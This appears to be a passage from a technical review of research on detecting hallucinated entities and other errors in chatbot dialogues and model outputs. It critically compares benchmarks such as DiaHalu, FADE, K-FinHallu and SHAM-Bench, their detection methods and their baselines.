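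A classifier trained on corrupted histories can therefore still find most swapped names. But this task is easier than the one in the DiCaprio example, because the input always includes the unaltered knowledge triples. The classifier can compare the reply with these correct facts and largely ignore the conversation.

The false history also does little to support the false reply. In FADE's example, the false mention of *Spider-Man* does not make Warner Bros. a more believable director of *The Dark Knight*. Das and colleagues define these errors as influenced by earlier hallucinations, but a rule chose the wrong name in the reply, so the history had no influence on it.

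Each classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of history, so the results don't show how well one trained on clean histories would work on corrupted ones. Das and colleagues mention that their models sometimes fail when the history is "convoluted", but they don't say how often.

### DiaHalu: errors from whole conversations

For *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected errors that arose when two copies of GPT-3.5, or two copies of GPT-4, discussed a topic they had been given. Some of the topics came from existing sets of factual questions, travel and restaurant bookings, bus enquiries and school mathematics problems.

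| Kind of dialogue | Dialogues | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-grounded | 371 | 46.4% |
| Task-oriented | 210 | 35.7% |
| Chit-chat | 263 | 37.6% |
| Reasoning | 259 | 50.2% |
| All | 1,103 | 43.2% |

In the first two kinds, one copy of the model played the user. The researchers reworded any of its lines that did not sound human, had the models continue from there, and labelled only the other copy's replies. They started with about 4,000 dialogues and removed many, partly to balance faulty and clean dialogues, so the shares are not estimates of how often these models hallucinate.

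Annotators marked the round and type of each error, with high agreement (Fleiss's kappa of 0.88). None of the five types is defined by entities, but most can involve them.

| Type | Meaning | When it concerns an entity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | Conflicts with the facts of the world | A name, date or number is false, such as a wrong distance from Neptune to Pluto |
| Incoherence | Contradicts the conversation or itself | The contradiction is about a name, date or number, such as the days a bus runs |
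| Overreliance | Accepts a false or unanswerable premise | The premise contains an invented or wrong entity |
| Irrelevance | Leaves the topic or misreads the question | Rarely |
| Reasoning error | Any error in a mathematical dialogue | A calculated number is wrong |

Non-factual errors make up 64% of the errors in DiaHalu's knowledge-grounded dialogues. The labels do not mark which words are false, so researchers can use the dataset to test whether a detector flags a conversation that contains an error, but not whether it identifies the incorrect entity.

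Chen and colleagues also examined whether errors lead to more errors. Most rounds that followed a hallucination contained another one, and the proportion of rounds with both an earlier and a current error grew as the conversation went on. Part of this growth comes from the counting method, because every error after a dialogue's first counts as following a hallucination. Errors may also cluster because some topics are hard throughout. A stronger test would compare the chance of an error after a false turn with the chance after a correct one, on equally difficult questions.

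In the original tests, only GPT-4 had an F1 above 50 for finding faulty dialogues. Flagging every dialogue would have given 60.

### Linking turns that share an entity

Rathore, Aneesh and Singh (2026), in *Temporal Graph Network*, represent the conversation as a graph instead of a continuous text. Their detector works in five steps:

1. A small encoder turns each dialogue turn into one list of numbers, which becomes a node.
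2. A directed link connects each turn to the next.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite extracts the named entities, and a further link connects any two turns that share one, however far apart they are.
4. A graph neural network updates each node with information from the nodes linked to it.
5. The detector combines the nodes, giving more weight to some than to others, and assigns the dialogue to one of DiaHalu's five error types or to "factual".

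The researchers trained on 80% of DiaHalu, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The last two rows of the table are calculated from DiaHalu's overall share of faulty dialogues.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Links between consecutive turns | 0.602 | 0.557 |
| Links between turns that share an entity | 0.622 | 0.584 |
| Both kinds of link | 0.613 | 0.531 |
| GCA, an earlier graph-based detector | 0.434 | 0.603 |
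| Flag every dialogue | 0.432 | 0.603 |
| Flag no dialogue | 0.568 | 0 |

GCA's scores are almost exactly those of a detector that flags everything, so it is a weak baseline for the large accuracy gain that Rathore and colleagues emphasise. Their best version is only about five percentage points more accurate than a detector that flags nothing. Entity links did slightly better than links between consecutive turns, but combining the two did not help further.

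The scores for each type of hallucination provide little evidence that the links help detect contradictions. With both kinds of link, F1 was 0.66 for reasoning errors, 0.33 for non-factual errors, 0.16 for overreliance and 0.02 for incoherence. Comparing turns should matter most for detecting incoherence, although DiaHalu has few examples of it to train on.

The detector's design may be part of the problem. It represents each turn as a single list of numbers, which one wrong name may barely change. Links based on names also miss pronouns. In the DiCaprio example, the third turn refers to the film only as "it", so no entity link would connect that turn to the one with the false title. And a link between two mentions of an invented person doesn't show that the person is invented. The detector classified a dialogue about a fictional Harvard professor, Chen Li, as factual even though it gave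 the most weight to turns describing him.

### Querying a database built from the dialogue

*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents TeQHallu, a method that needs no training. A language model turns the evidence into a database by writing commands in SQL, a standard database language, to create tables and fill them with facts. It then writes queries to look up the claims in a response, and compares the results with its own first judgement before deciding.

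For DiaHalu, Vukovic and colleagues built each database from the dialogue being checked. They tested the method on the 210 task-oriented dialogues, 75 of which contain a hallucination. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain prompt | 74.2 | 30.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 73.2 | 40.0 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4 | Database | 53.3 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
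| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Plain prompt | 60.0 | 36.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning | 69.8 | 40.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Database | 57.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain prompt | 36.9 | 97.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Database | 58.9 | 57.3 | 58.1 |

The database corrected opposite faults in GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 missed most faulty dialogues, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 198 of the 210 dialogues. With the database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 73, of which 43 were faulty. But flagging every dialogue would give an F1 of 52.6, only about five points below the scores with the database.

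Only part of the gain comes from the database. For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, step-by-step reasoning without a database produced about half of the improvement over the plain prompt. The method also uses five prompts and 4,500 to 9,700 input tokens per response, compared with one prompt and 800 to 1,800 tokens for direct judgement.

A database built from the conversation can reveal a contradiction, such as two different departure times for one train, but not a false entity that the whole conversation accepts. In the DiCaprio example, the database would record *Catch Me If You Can* as the film in question, so a query would find nothing wrong with Spielberg. However, Vukovic and colleagues report clear gains on non-factual errors and overreliance, but almost no change in GPT-4's F1 for recognising incoherence (44.8 to 45.0). The extra steps may have helped the model use what it already knew.

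Adding outside information did not help in their one test of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 42 faulty dialogues with a shared database built beforehand from MultiWOZ, the collection of booking dialogues behind many of the topics, and 43 without it.

### K-FinHallu: retrieved documents and follow-up questions

K-FinHallu, the dataset of Korean financial conversations by Cho and colleagues, includes both conversation history and outside evidence. GPT-4o rewrote the customer's questions with pronouns and omissions so that they depended on earlier turns. After several turns, the pipeline sometimes inserted a question asking the assistant to confirm something it had said before.

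Each turn comes with ten retrieved passages. Cho and colleagues searched for them with a standalone version of the question, so the search didn't have to resolve words like "it". A live system would have to work out the standalone question from the conversation, and could carry over an earlier mistake. In the DiCaprio example, it might search for the director of *Catch Me If You Can*.

The researchers then introduced five types of error:

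- a contradiction of the passages or the conversation;
- an unsupported detail or opinion;
- an irrelevant answer;
- a refusal although the passages contain the answer;
- an answer although they do not.

The test set has 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated samples from 202 conversations. The detector takes the conversation history, the question, the passages and the latest answer as input, and classifies that answer as faithful or hallucinated.

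| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.912 | 0.795 | 0.849 |
| GPT-5 | 0.877 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 0.780 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.732 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.520 | 0.958 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.850 | 0.533 | 0.655 |

Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.667, so the two smallest models here were of little use. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models missed fewer wrong numbers, but even the 32-billion-parameter version was hardly better at detecting confused financial terms.

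Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,624 samples to distinguish faithful answers, hallucinations, justified refusals and unjustified refusals. Its accuracy rose from 0.688 to 0.822, and to 0.896 when the training data included a short explanation of each label. GPT-5 scored 0.855 without this training. The explanations first stated whether the passages could answer the question and then judged the response, so they improved accuracy by teaching the model to check the evidence in that order. The model received the conversation as ordinary text.

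Detecting many of these errors may not require the conversation history. A wrong interest rate contradicts the retrieved passage regardless of what the customer asked earlier, and some samples consist of a single turn. Experts confirmed 224 hallucinations in a deployed Korean financial chatbot, and only 11 of them (5%) were inconsistencies with the earlier conversation. K-FinHallu has one inserted error per conversation, so it does not test detection of errors that build on each other.

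### Does modelling the conversation help?

There is only weak evidence that a graph or database helps more than placing the dialogue history in the input. Rathore and colleagues did not compare their graph with a classifier that reads the same dialogue as plain text. The evidence for the database is stronger, because the plain prompts it beat also contained the whole dialogue. However, the database method also added several reasoning steps, which may explain some of the improvement.

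Vukovic and colleagues separated these two effects only on RAGTruth, which contains no conversations. Direct judgement by Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average F1 of 61.6 on that dataset. Checking one claim at a time raised it to 65.7, and the database raised it to 71.3. Structured evidence may therefore help on its own, but this result does not show whether it helps track entities across turns.

It is uncertain whether even the plain history helps detection. Das and colleagues found that four previous turns worked best but did not publish the scores for other lengths, and Cho and colleagues did not test their detectors without the history. To settle this, researchers would need to run one detector on the same replies with no history, with the history as text, and with the added structure, using the same number of reasoning steps each time. They would also need word-level labels and conversations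 in which a false entity agrees with an earlier one.

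## Do detectors trained on made-up errors catch real ones?

Many of the detectors described so far were trained and tested on the same kind of synthetic errors. A high score on such a test shows that a detector can find swaps, but not that it can find a chatbot's own mistakes.

### The critic on GPT-2's own replies

In 2021, Dziri and colleagues tested their critic on natural errors. They had GPT-2 write 500 replies with greedy decoding and asked people to mark the text that the supplied triples did not support (Krippendorff's alpha 0.73). They then trained three versions of the critic on errors made by swapping entities in OpenDialKG's human replies. The training data contained no natural errors.

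| Swaps in the training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic only | 44.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| Extrinsic only | 68.7 | 46.9 | 55.8 |
| Both kinds | 83.1 | 61.0 | 70.4 |

The best version of the detector was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed 39% of the errors people had marked. Training on intrinsic swaps alone worked badly, probably because GPT-2 seldom makes intrinsic errors, but adding them to the extrinsic swaps raised both precision and recall. Each corrupted reply received only one kind of swap, so the mixture contained fewer extrinsic examples than the extrinsic-only set. The variety of errors therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of extrinsic examples.

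Dziri and colleagues concluded that their swaps were effective. They did not train a critic on natural errors for comparison or report how their critic scored on held-out swaps, so the results don't show how much performance it lost in moving from synthetic errors to natural ones.

The critic did better on whole replies, an easier test than marking the hallucinated words. People checked 200 flagged replies from each of three dialogue systems and found a hallucination in 95.5% to 97.5% of them.

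The check covered only flagged replies, so it did not directly measure how many faulty replies the critic missed, but other figures allow a rough estimate. The critic flagged 19.0% of GPT-2's replies. If 97.5% of those flags were right, it correctly flagged 18.6% of all replies. In the earlier study of greedy decoding, people found errors in 21.3% of replies, which implies that the critic caught about 87% of faulty ones. The three percentages come from different samples, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

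### FADE's human-verified test

Das and colleagues tested their classifiers on 500 items that people had checked. For comparison, they also tested a RoBERTa-large model trained on the critic's two kinds of swap.

| Training data | Utterance F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's swaps | 83.8 | 68.2 |
| FADE, observed mixture | 90.2 | 70.3 |
| FADE, balanced mixture | 92.3 | 78.6 |
| FADE, Intrinsic+ | 93.0 | 84.3 |
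| FADE, Extrinsic+ | 94.0 | 85.7 |

Das and colleagues report an utterance F1 of 94.0 on 500 items, but GPT-2 wrote only 200 of those replies. The other 300 items come from FADE's own mixtures, and they do not report separate scores for the two parts, so the result is limited evidence that FADE prepares a classifier for real errors.

A classifier could reach this score while missing many natural errors. If both parts have the same error rates as the data they came from, about 150 of the 300 FADE items contain a swap and about 55 of the 200 GPT-2 replies contain a natural error. A classifier that found all 150 swaps, missed 23 of the 55 natural errors and raised no false alarms would have an overall F1 of 94.1 but a recall of only 58% on natural errors. The real classifier may have done much better, but the published score is also consistent with recall this low.

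The test also favours FADE over the critic's data, because most of its items were made with FADE's methods. All four FADE classifiers scored higher on it than on their own synthetic test sets. The score of the classifier trained on the observed mixture rose from 77.7 to 90.2, although natural errors should be at least as hard to find as swaps. A larger share of faulty replies in the new test would explain part of the rise. Some test items may also have been in the training data, since a reply from one mixture's test split could have appeared in another's training split.

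The observed mixture, which copies GPT-2's error proportions, produced the lowest scores of the four. One would expect it to do better if the 500 items mainly tested natural errors.

In Zhang and colleagues' later test on natural errors, a classifier trained on FADE did clearly worse than one trained on rewrites of a chatbot's own replies.

Detectors trained on replies from dialogue systems can also transfer poorly. Das and colleagues tested a RoBERTa-large trained on BEGIN, a dataset of such replies, and it had an utterance F1 of 15.4 on the 500 items. They suggest that hallucinations in such datasets are more often unrequested information than wrong entities.

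### Swapping the training and test errors

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained some probes on synthetic errors and others on natural errors, then tested each probe on both kinds. Neither dialogue study made this comparison.

The natural errors came from Llama-2-13B, which summarised news articles, described restaurants from a list of attributes, and continued conversations from the Conv-FEVER dataset using one supplied sentence of knowledge. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to make each response faithful, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it.

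For the synthetic summaries, the researchers used an existing dataset in which people had edited correct summaries by hand. For the other two tasks, they kept the human-written response and changed the evidence, using changes that ChatGPT proposed and correcting the ones that failed. In one Conv-FEVER example, the reply calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century. The evidence originally described him as a major cultural icon, but the altered version describes him as one of the least well-known musicians, so the reply now contradicts it.

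The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a response contains a hallucination. The guessing column gives the scores of a random guesser. The researchers tuned how often it flags responses to get the best F1 on natural errors.

| Training errors | Test errors | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
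| None (guessing) | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On dialogue, the probe trained on synthetic errors had a high F1, but it was only 0.04 above random guessing, while the probe trained on natural errors was 0.15 above. Random guessing also has a high F1 because about 70% of the natural replies contain a hallucination. The smaller gap rests on few examples, since the dialogue set has only 924 natural replies and a fifth of them are reserved for testing. On restaurant descriptions, a probe with a nearly perfect score on synthetic errors was no better than guessing on natural ones.

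For summaries, however, training on synthetic errors gave the probe most of the advantage of training on natural ones, even with a smaller training set. But transfer from natural to synthetic errors almost completely failed. CH-Wang and colleagues think this may be because the two sets of annotation instructions differed.

The two kinds of data also differ in who wrote the responses. People wrote the responses in the synthetic sets, and Llama-2 only processed them, whereas Llama-2 wrote the natural responses itself. Because a probe reads activations, this difference could hurt its performance even if the errors were identical. The altered evidence may also have given the probe a clue, since the faulty dialogue examples contained a sentence rewritten by ChatGPT or a researcher, while the clean ones contained the original. A probe that learned to recognise rewritten evidence would do well on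 synthetic examples, but that would not help it on natural ones.

The dialogue result also isn't specific to entities, because CH-Wang and colleagues created errors in names, predicates, times, places, and what a pronoun refers to.

### A rule that only looks for missing names

A shortcut is a pattern that separates faulty examples from clean ones in a dataset, but not in real use. For entity swaps, an obvious candidate is a rule that flags every name absent from the evidence, regardless of the claim made about it. The table shows how this rule performs on the running example, assuming that the graph links Nolan to both films and to the United States.

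| Reply | Evidence is the two supplied facts | Evidence is everything one link from Nolan |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Nolan was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | Flags *Insomnia* and *Inception* | Flags nothing |
| Steven Spielberg was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | Flags all three names | Flags only Spielberg |
| United States of America was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | Flags all three names | Flags nothing |

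The rule checks the Spielberg reply perfectly with the wider evidence but misses the absurd reply about the United States. With the narrower evidence, it flags two correct film titles every time.

The rule finds every false name in the extrinsic swaps, because the researchers chose replacements from outside the graph around the topic, but it misses all the intrinsic swaps, because those use names from a supplied triple. Its precision depends on how many unsupported names appear in the clean replies. If there were none, the rule would have a perfect score on a set of extrinsic swaps, and so would any classifier that had learned it.

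In OpenDialKG, 54.8% of the clean replies mention an unsupported entity. Suppose a test has 1,000 clean replies and 1,000 corrupted ones, with the critic's mixture of 60% extrinsic and 40% intrinsic swaps. Suppose also that the 54.8% rate applies to both the clean replies and those with an intrinsic swap.

| Reply | Number | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic swap | 600 | 600 |
| Intrinsic swap | 400 | 219 |
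| Clean | 1,000 | 548 |

The rule would have a precision of 60%, a recall of 82% and an utterance F1 of 0.69, barely above the 0.67 for flagging every reply. The 219 flags on intrinsic swaps would also point to the wrong names. The unsupported names in OpenDialKG therefore make this shortcut much less useful. The critic flagged very few human replies, so it evidently did not rely on the shortcut.

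The rule might do better on GPT-2's natural errors, which were mostly extrinsic. Dziri and colleagues compared the critic only with other trained versions of itself, though a name lookup would have been an informative baseline.

A simple lookup that checks whether each name appears in the evidence would be much less useful for a chatbot that finds the right document but misreports it, because all the names may be in the evidence. Such misreporting is common in newer models with web search. The lookup would also reject a correct name in a different form, such as "the US" for "United States of America", or a reasonable rounding of a number.

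### Text similarity and probes in PARALLAX

Errors written by language models can also contain shortcuts. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods, most of them based on a model's activations, on six datasets. As a control, they compared each answer's wording with the reference answer's using TF-IDF, which weights words much as BM25 does. This control used neither the evidence nor any activations, yet it had an AUC of 0.98 on a sample of 500 question-answering items from HaluEval.

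The control has access to the correct answer, which a detector in use would not have. An answer worded like the reference is very likely to be correct, so the high AUC does not show that HaluEval's false answers can be recognized on their own. This access becomes a problem when a detector has it too. In four of the six datasets, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the prompt contains both the correct and the false answer, so activations can reflect the comparison between them.

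To see how much the shortcut mattered, they reran one of their own probes on HaluEval with answers the model had generated freely. The probe's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Freely generated answers also contain different errors, so the shortcut may not account for the whole drop.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained probes to tell original answers from altered ones, then tested them on the natural errors in RAGTruth. Training on entity swaps alone gave an AUC of 0.54, changed numbers gave 0.53, and a combination of four kinds of change gave 0.57.

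These scores are close to chance, but the swaps may not be the cause, since two probes trained on RAGTruth's human labels of natural errors also scored near chance, with AUCs of 0.46 and 0.47. All the probes averaged the activations over the whole response or used a single token, which could hide one wrong name in a long answer. Text classifiers, which compare the answer with its source, do much better on the same dataset.

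Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested on a small sample, a fifth of 500 RAGTruth responses. With about 100 responses, an AUC of 0.54 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way. The paper's text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. None of the six datasets consists of dialogue, so the study is better evidence about how benchmarks can mislead than about how well swaps train a chatbot's detector.

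### Real errors in peer reviews

The most favourable result for synthetic training comes from another kind of text. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, trained detectors to find statements in peer reviews that the reviewed paper does not support. They created the training errors in four steps:

1. They collected human-written reviews of machine-learning papers and kept those that agreed with the meta-review, which summarises all the reviews of a paper.
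2. They matched each sentence with suitable errors from a list of 205 specific types, such as replacing the year of a citation.
3. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the sentence to include the error.
4. The model compared the two versions, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that still meant the same.

For the test on natural errors, two experts read 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found hallucinations in 20 reviews, or 1.7%. The errors in the detectors' training data were all synthetic, and the reviews came from a different conference.

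| Detector | Faulty reviews found, of 20 | Clean reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 faulty reviews and 22.1% of the clean ones. This false positive rate is per review, and reviews in the dataset average 27 sentences. If a false alarm on any sentence flags the whole review and such alarms are independent, a rate of 0.9% per sentence would produce the same result. The 22.1% therefore can't be compared with the 10% per entity used to evaluate probes.

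On real reviews, only 20 of the detector's 272 flags (about 7%) were right. On synthetic reviews from the same conference, about half of which contained an error, 87% were right. Most of the difference is because faulty reviews are much rarer among the real ones, but the false positive rate was also higher there, at 22% compared with about 13% on the synthetic reviews.

One reason may be that Lin and colleagues built the synthetic set from selected reviews, while the real reviews were unfiltered. They also found that the detector flagged reviewers who had only repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. In a separate check, they inspected 200 flagged passages from a larger set of real reviews and confirmed only 11 as hallucinations.

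The trained model found all 20 errors, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 83% to 100%. The same model found 19 of the 20 with a prompt alone, so training on synthetic errors added only one detection, though it also removed 85 false alarms. For the smaller Qwen model, training added two detections and removed 124 false alarms. Training therefore helped modestly, mainly by reducing false alarms.

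Some of the confirmed errors resemble entity swaps. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it had used Phi-2, and another asked why a threshold was 0.5 when the paper had set it at 0.2. But Lin and colleagues studied reviews that they treat as human-written, so their test shows that detectors trained on synthetic errors can catch natural ones, not that they can catch a chatbot's.

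Lin and colleagues propose using the trained detector as a first screen, which would leave a person or a stronger model with 272 reviews to check instead of 1,161. Claude Opus 4.7 could do that second check. It could also replace the detector and check every review, if missing three of the 20 faulty reviews were acceptable and the cost were not too high.

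## Do detectors work in other domains and on other models?

The text a detector checks in use rarely matches its training data. The subject or task may be new, as when a detector trained on conversations about films has to check medical advice. The new labels may follow a different definition of hallucination, or a different model may write the replies. Researchers often call success under any of these changes "generalisation", although each change can make a detector fail for a different reason.

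A change in the definition of hallucination is easy to overlook because the text can stay the same. In the correct reply about *The Dark Knight*, a factuality dataset labels *Insomnia* and *Inception* as correct, while a strict-faithfulness dataset labels both as errors, so no detector can agree with both datasets.

### FADE on two other dialogue datasets

Das and colleagues tested their utterance classifiers on BEGIN and FaithDial without training on either (zero-shot transfer). In both datasets, replies are judged against a passage of text instead of triples. BEGIN's labels distinguish fully supported replies, replies with unsupported content, and generic replies. FaithDial is built from human conversations about Wikipedia articles, in which crowd workers rewrote the unsupported replies to follow the passage.

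A reply can be unsupported in this sense without containing a wrong name. If the only fact in the passage is that Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, the reply "I saw it twice and loved it" is unsupported because it adds a personal experience. Under FADE's labels, the same reply would be clean because nobody swapped an entity in it. The test therefore changes the definition, subject, form of evidence and source of replies all at once.

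The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The classifier in the last row was trained on MNLI, a general dataset of sentence pairs labeled for textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from the other).

| Training data | Encoder | BEGIN | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADE, intrinsic hard | RoBERTa-base | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| FADE, history-corrupted intrinsic | RoBERTa-base | 43.2 | 63.1 |
| FADE, intrinsic hard | RoBERTa-large | 44.4 | 64.1 |
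| FADE, history-corrupted intrinsic | RoBERTa-large | 55.1 | 71.4 |
| Textual entailment | RoBERTa-large | 61.1 | 81.6 |

The best classifier from Das and colleagues scores 6 points below a model with no training on hallucinations on BEGIN, and 10 points below it on FaithDial. These results don't support their conclusion that their models "can generalize well" to the two datasets. They say the benchmarks contain fundamentally different hallucinations, which may explain the low scores but doesn't show that the models generalize well.

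According to the paper's list of limitations, models trained on FADE's extrinsic sets do not generalise well to these benchmarks, which also weakens the claim. The published table omits those models. Most of GPT-2's errors were extrinsic, so the training data that best represents a chatbot's errors transferred worst.

Even the published scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the size of the training set, 25%, by comparing results on the same two benchmarks. They also cite earlier papers for the entailment model's scores, so a difference in scoring could change the size of the gap.

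Transfer in the opposite direction was far worse. On FADE's 500 human-verified items, the entailment model had an F1 of 12.5 and a model trained on FaithDial had 22.1. With perfect precision, an F1 of 12.5 would mean the entailment model caught fewer than 7% of the faulty replies. The unfamiliar format of the triples is one possible cause. A difference in definition can't easily explain these low scores, because a model that flags every unsupported statement should flag too many of these replies, not too few.

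### Six tasks in SHAM-Bench

FADE's test used two datasets and encoders from 2019. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 examples with human labels from six existing datasets. The examples cover six tasks, none of them dialogue: answering questions with a supplied context, answering questions without one, describing structured data, writing biographies, summarizing and translating. GPT-5 retrieved evidence for the datasets that came without it.

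The researchers compared five ways of marking false spans:

- LettuceDetect-large, the encoder trained on RAGTruth;
- a Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on the same data;
- FAVA, a Llama-2-7B that learned from errors inserted into Wikipedia-based passages;
- PsiloQA's encoder, which learned from model-written answers with labels by GPT-4o;
- GPT-5-mini with a prompt, reasoning before it answers.

Three of the six tasks include test data from RAGTruth. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published scores, separate these tasks from the others.

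| Detector | Span F1, all six tasks | Three tasks with RAGTruth data | Other three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.663 | 0.373 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.542 | 0.454 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.301 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.438 | 0.325 |
| PsiloQA encoder | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.306 |

The two detectors trained on RAGTruth score highest on tasks that include RAGTruth data but score much lower on other tasks, while GPT-5-mini's scores vary less. The fine-tuned Llama's narrow overall lead therefore depends on the benchmark's share of RAGTruth examples, which is about 41%. When the detectors only had to flag whole sentences, GPT-5-mini led overall with 0.691, compared with 0.638 for both RAGTruth detectors.

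Scores can also fall when the task stays the same. The fine-tuned Llama scored 0.835 on summaries from RAGTruth, but only 0.323 and 0.357 on summaries from two other datasets. The three datasets differ in the annotators' rules, the models that wrote the summaries and the share of hallucinated words, which ranges from 3% in RAGTruth to 47% in the oldest dataset.

Huang and Lane trace much of the problem to that last difference. The fine-tuned Llama flags text at about the rate that errors occur in its training data, whatever it is checking, so it misses errors where they are common. PsiloQA's encoder, by contrast, was trained on examples of which 96% contain errors, and it flags nearly every answer.

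The scoring probably magnifies this effect. Some detectors score well above zero on examples with no labelled error, where ordinary F1 would be zero or undefined, so a detector apparently gets full marks for flagging nothing on a clean example. A detector that has learned to flag little on mostly clean data therefore gets much of its score this way. This scoring would help to explain why the same Llama scores 0.865 on RAGTruth's questions here, but only 52.7% on RAGTruth when other researchers pool the marked text.

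### The biographies in HalluEntity

The 152 ChatGPT-generated biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled unit by unit come closest to entity-level detection. In these texts, 22.7% of the words are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every word would have an F1 of about 0.37.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.525 |
| Flag every word | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
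| PsiloQA encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.363 |
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.354 |
| FAVA | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.244 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.198 |

By this measure, none of the four fine-tuned detectors beat flagging everything, though the Llama and FAVA were more precise. LettuceDetect's precision was below the share of words that were false, so flagging words at random would have done better.

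Part of this failure may come from a difference in how hallucination is defined. LettuceDetect was trained to flag whatever the evidence does not support, but HalluEntity's labels record whether a statement is true. A strict faithfulness detector will flag a correct date of birth if the retrieved evidence omits it, which lowers precision. GPT-5-mini can also use its own knowledge of the person.

Prompting does not fully solve the problem either. When Huang and Lane automatically tuned the prompt on a handful of examples per task, the score on biographies fell from 0.525 to 0.476. Reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's score on biographies from 0.486 to 0.525 but lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 0.362 to 0.328. GPT-5-mini dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

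Noisy labels also limit how well any detector can score on the benchmark. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped 74.9% of the labelled spans. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed and attributed 64% of the misses to faulty labels. That share is a rough estimate, because nobody checked GPT-5.4's judgments by hand.

### When a detector recognises the task instead of the error

SHAM-Bench includes no detectors that read a model's activations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested several, all of which judge whole answers. They included ReDeEP, which compares how much a model relies on the supplied text with how much it relies on its stored knowledge, and SAPLMA, a small network that reads a hidden state.

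On RAGTruth responses by Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.73 across all tasks combined. Its AUC on each task separately was lower: 0.64 on answers to questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions of businesses, which is worse than chance. A detector can have a higher AUC on the combined tasks than on any single task because the tasks have different hallucination rates. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 52% of the answers, 46% of the summaries and 86% of the business descriptions.

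Dubanowska and colleagues showed the effect of this difference with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUC was 0.71, slightly above SAPLMA's 0.70, even though it doesn't examine any claims. The prompts for business descriptions contain data in a distinctive format, and a linear probe could recognise them from the activations every time. A detector may therefore score well on the full dataset mainly because it can tell the tasks apart.

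This shortcut does not help on another dataset. The researchers tuned ReDeEP and trained the other detectors on RAGTruth, then tested them all on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The same model generated the answers in both datasets, so a change of answering model can't explain the drop. But the labeling methods differed. People labeled RAGTruth, while a language model labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers.

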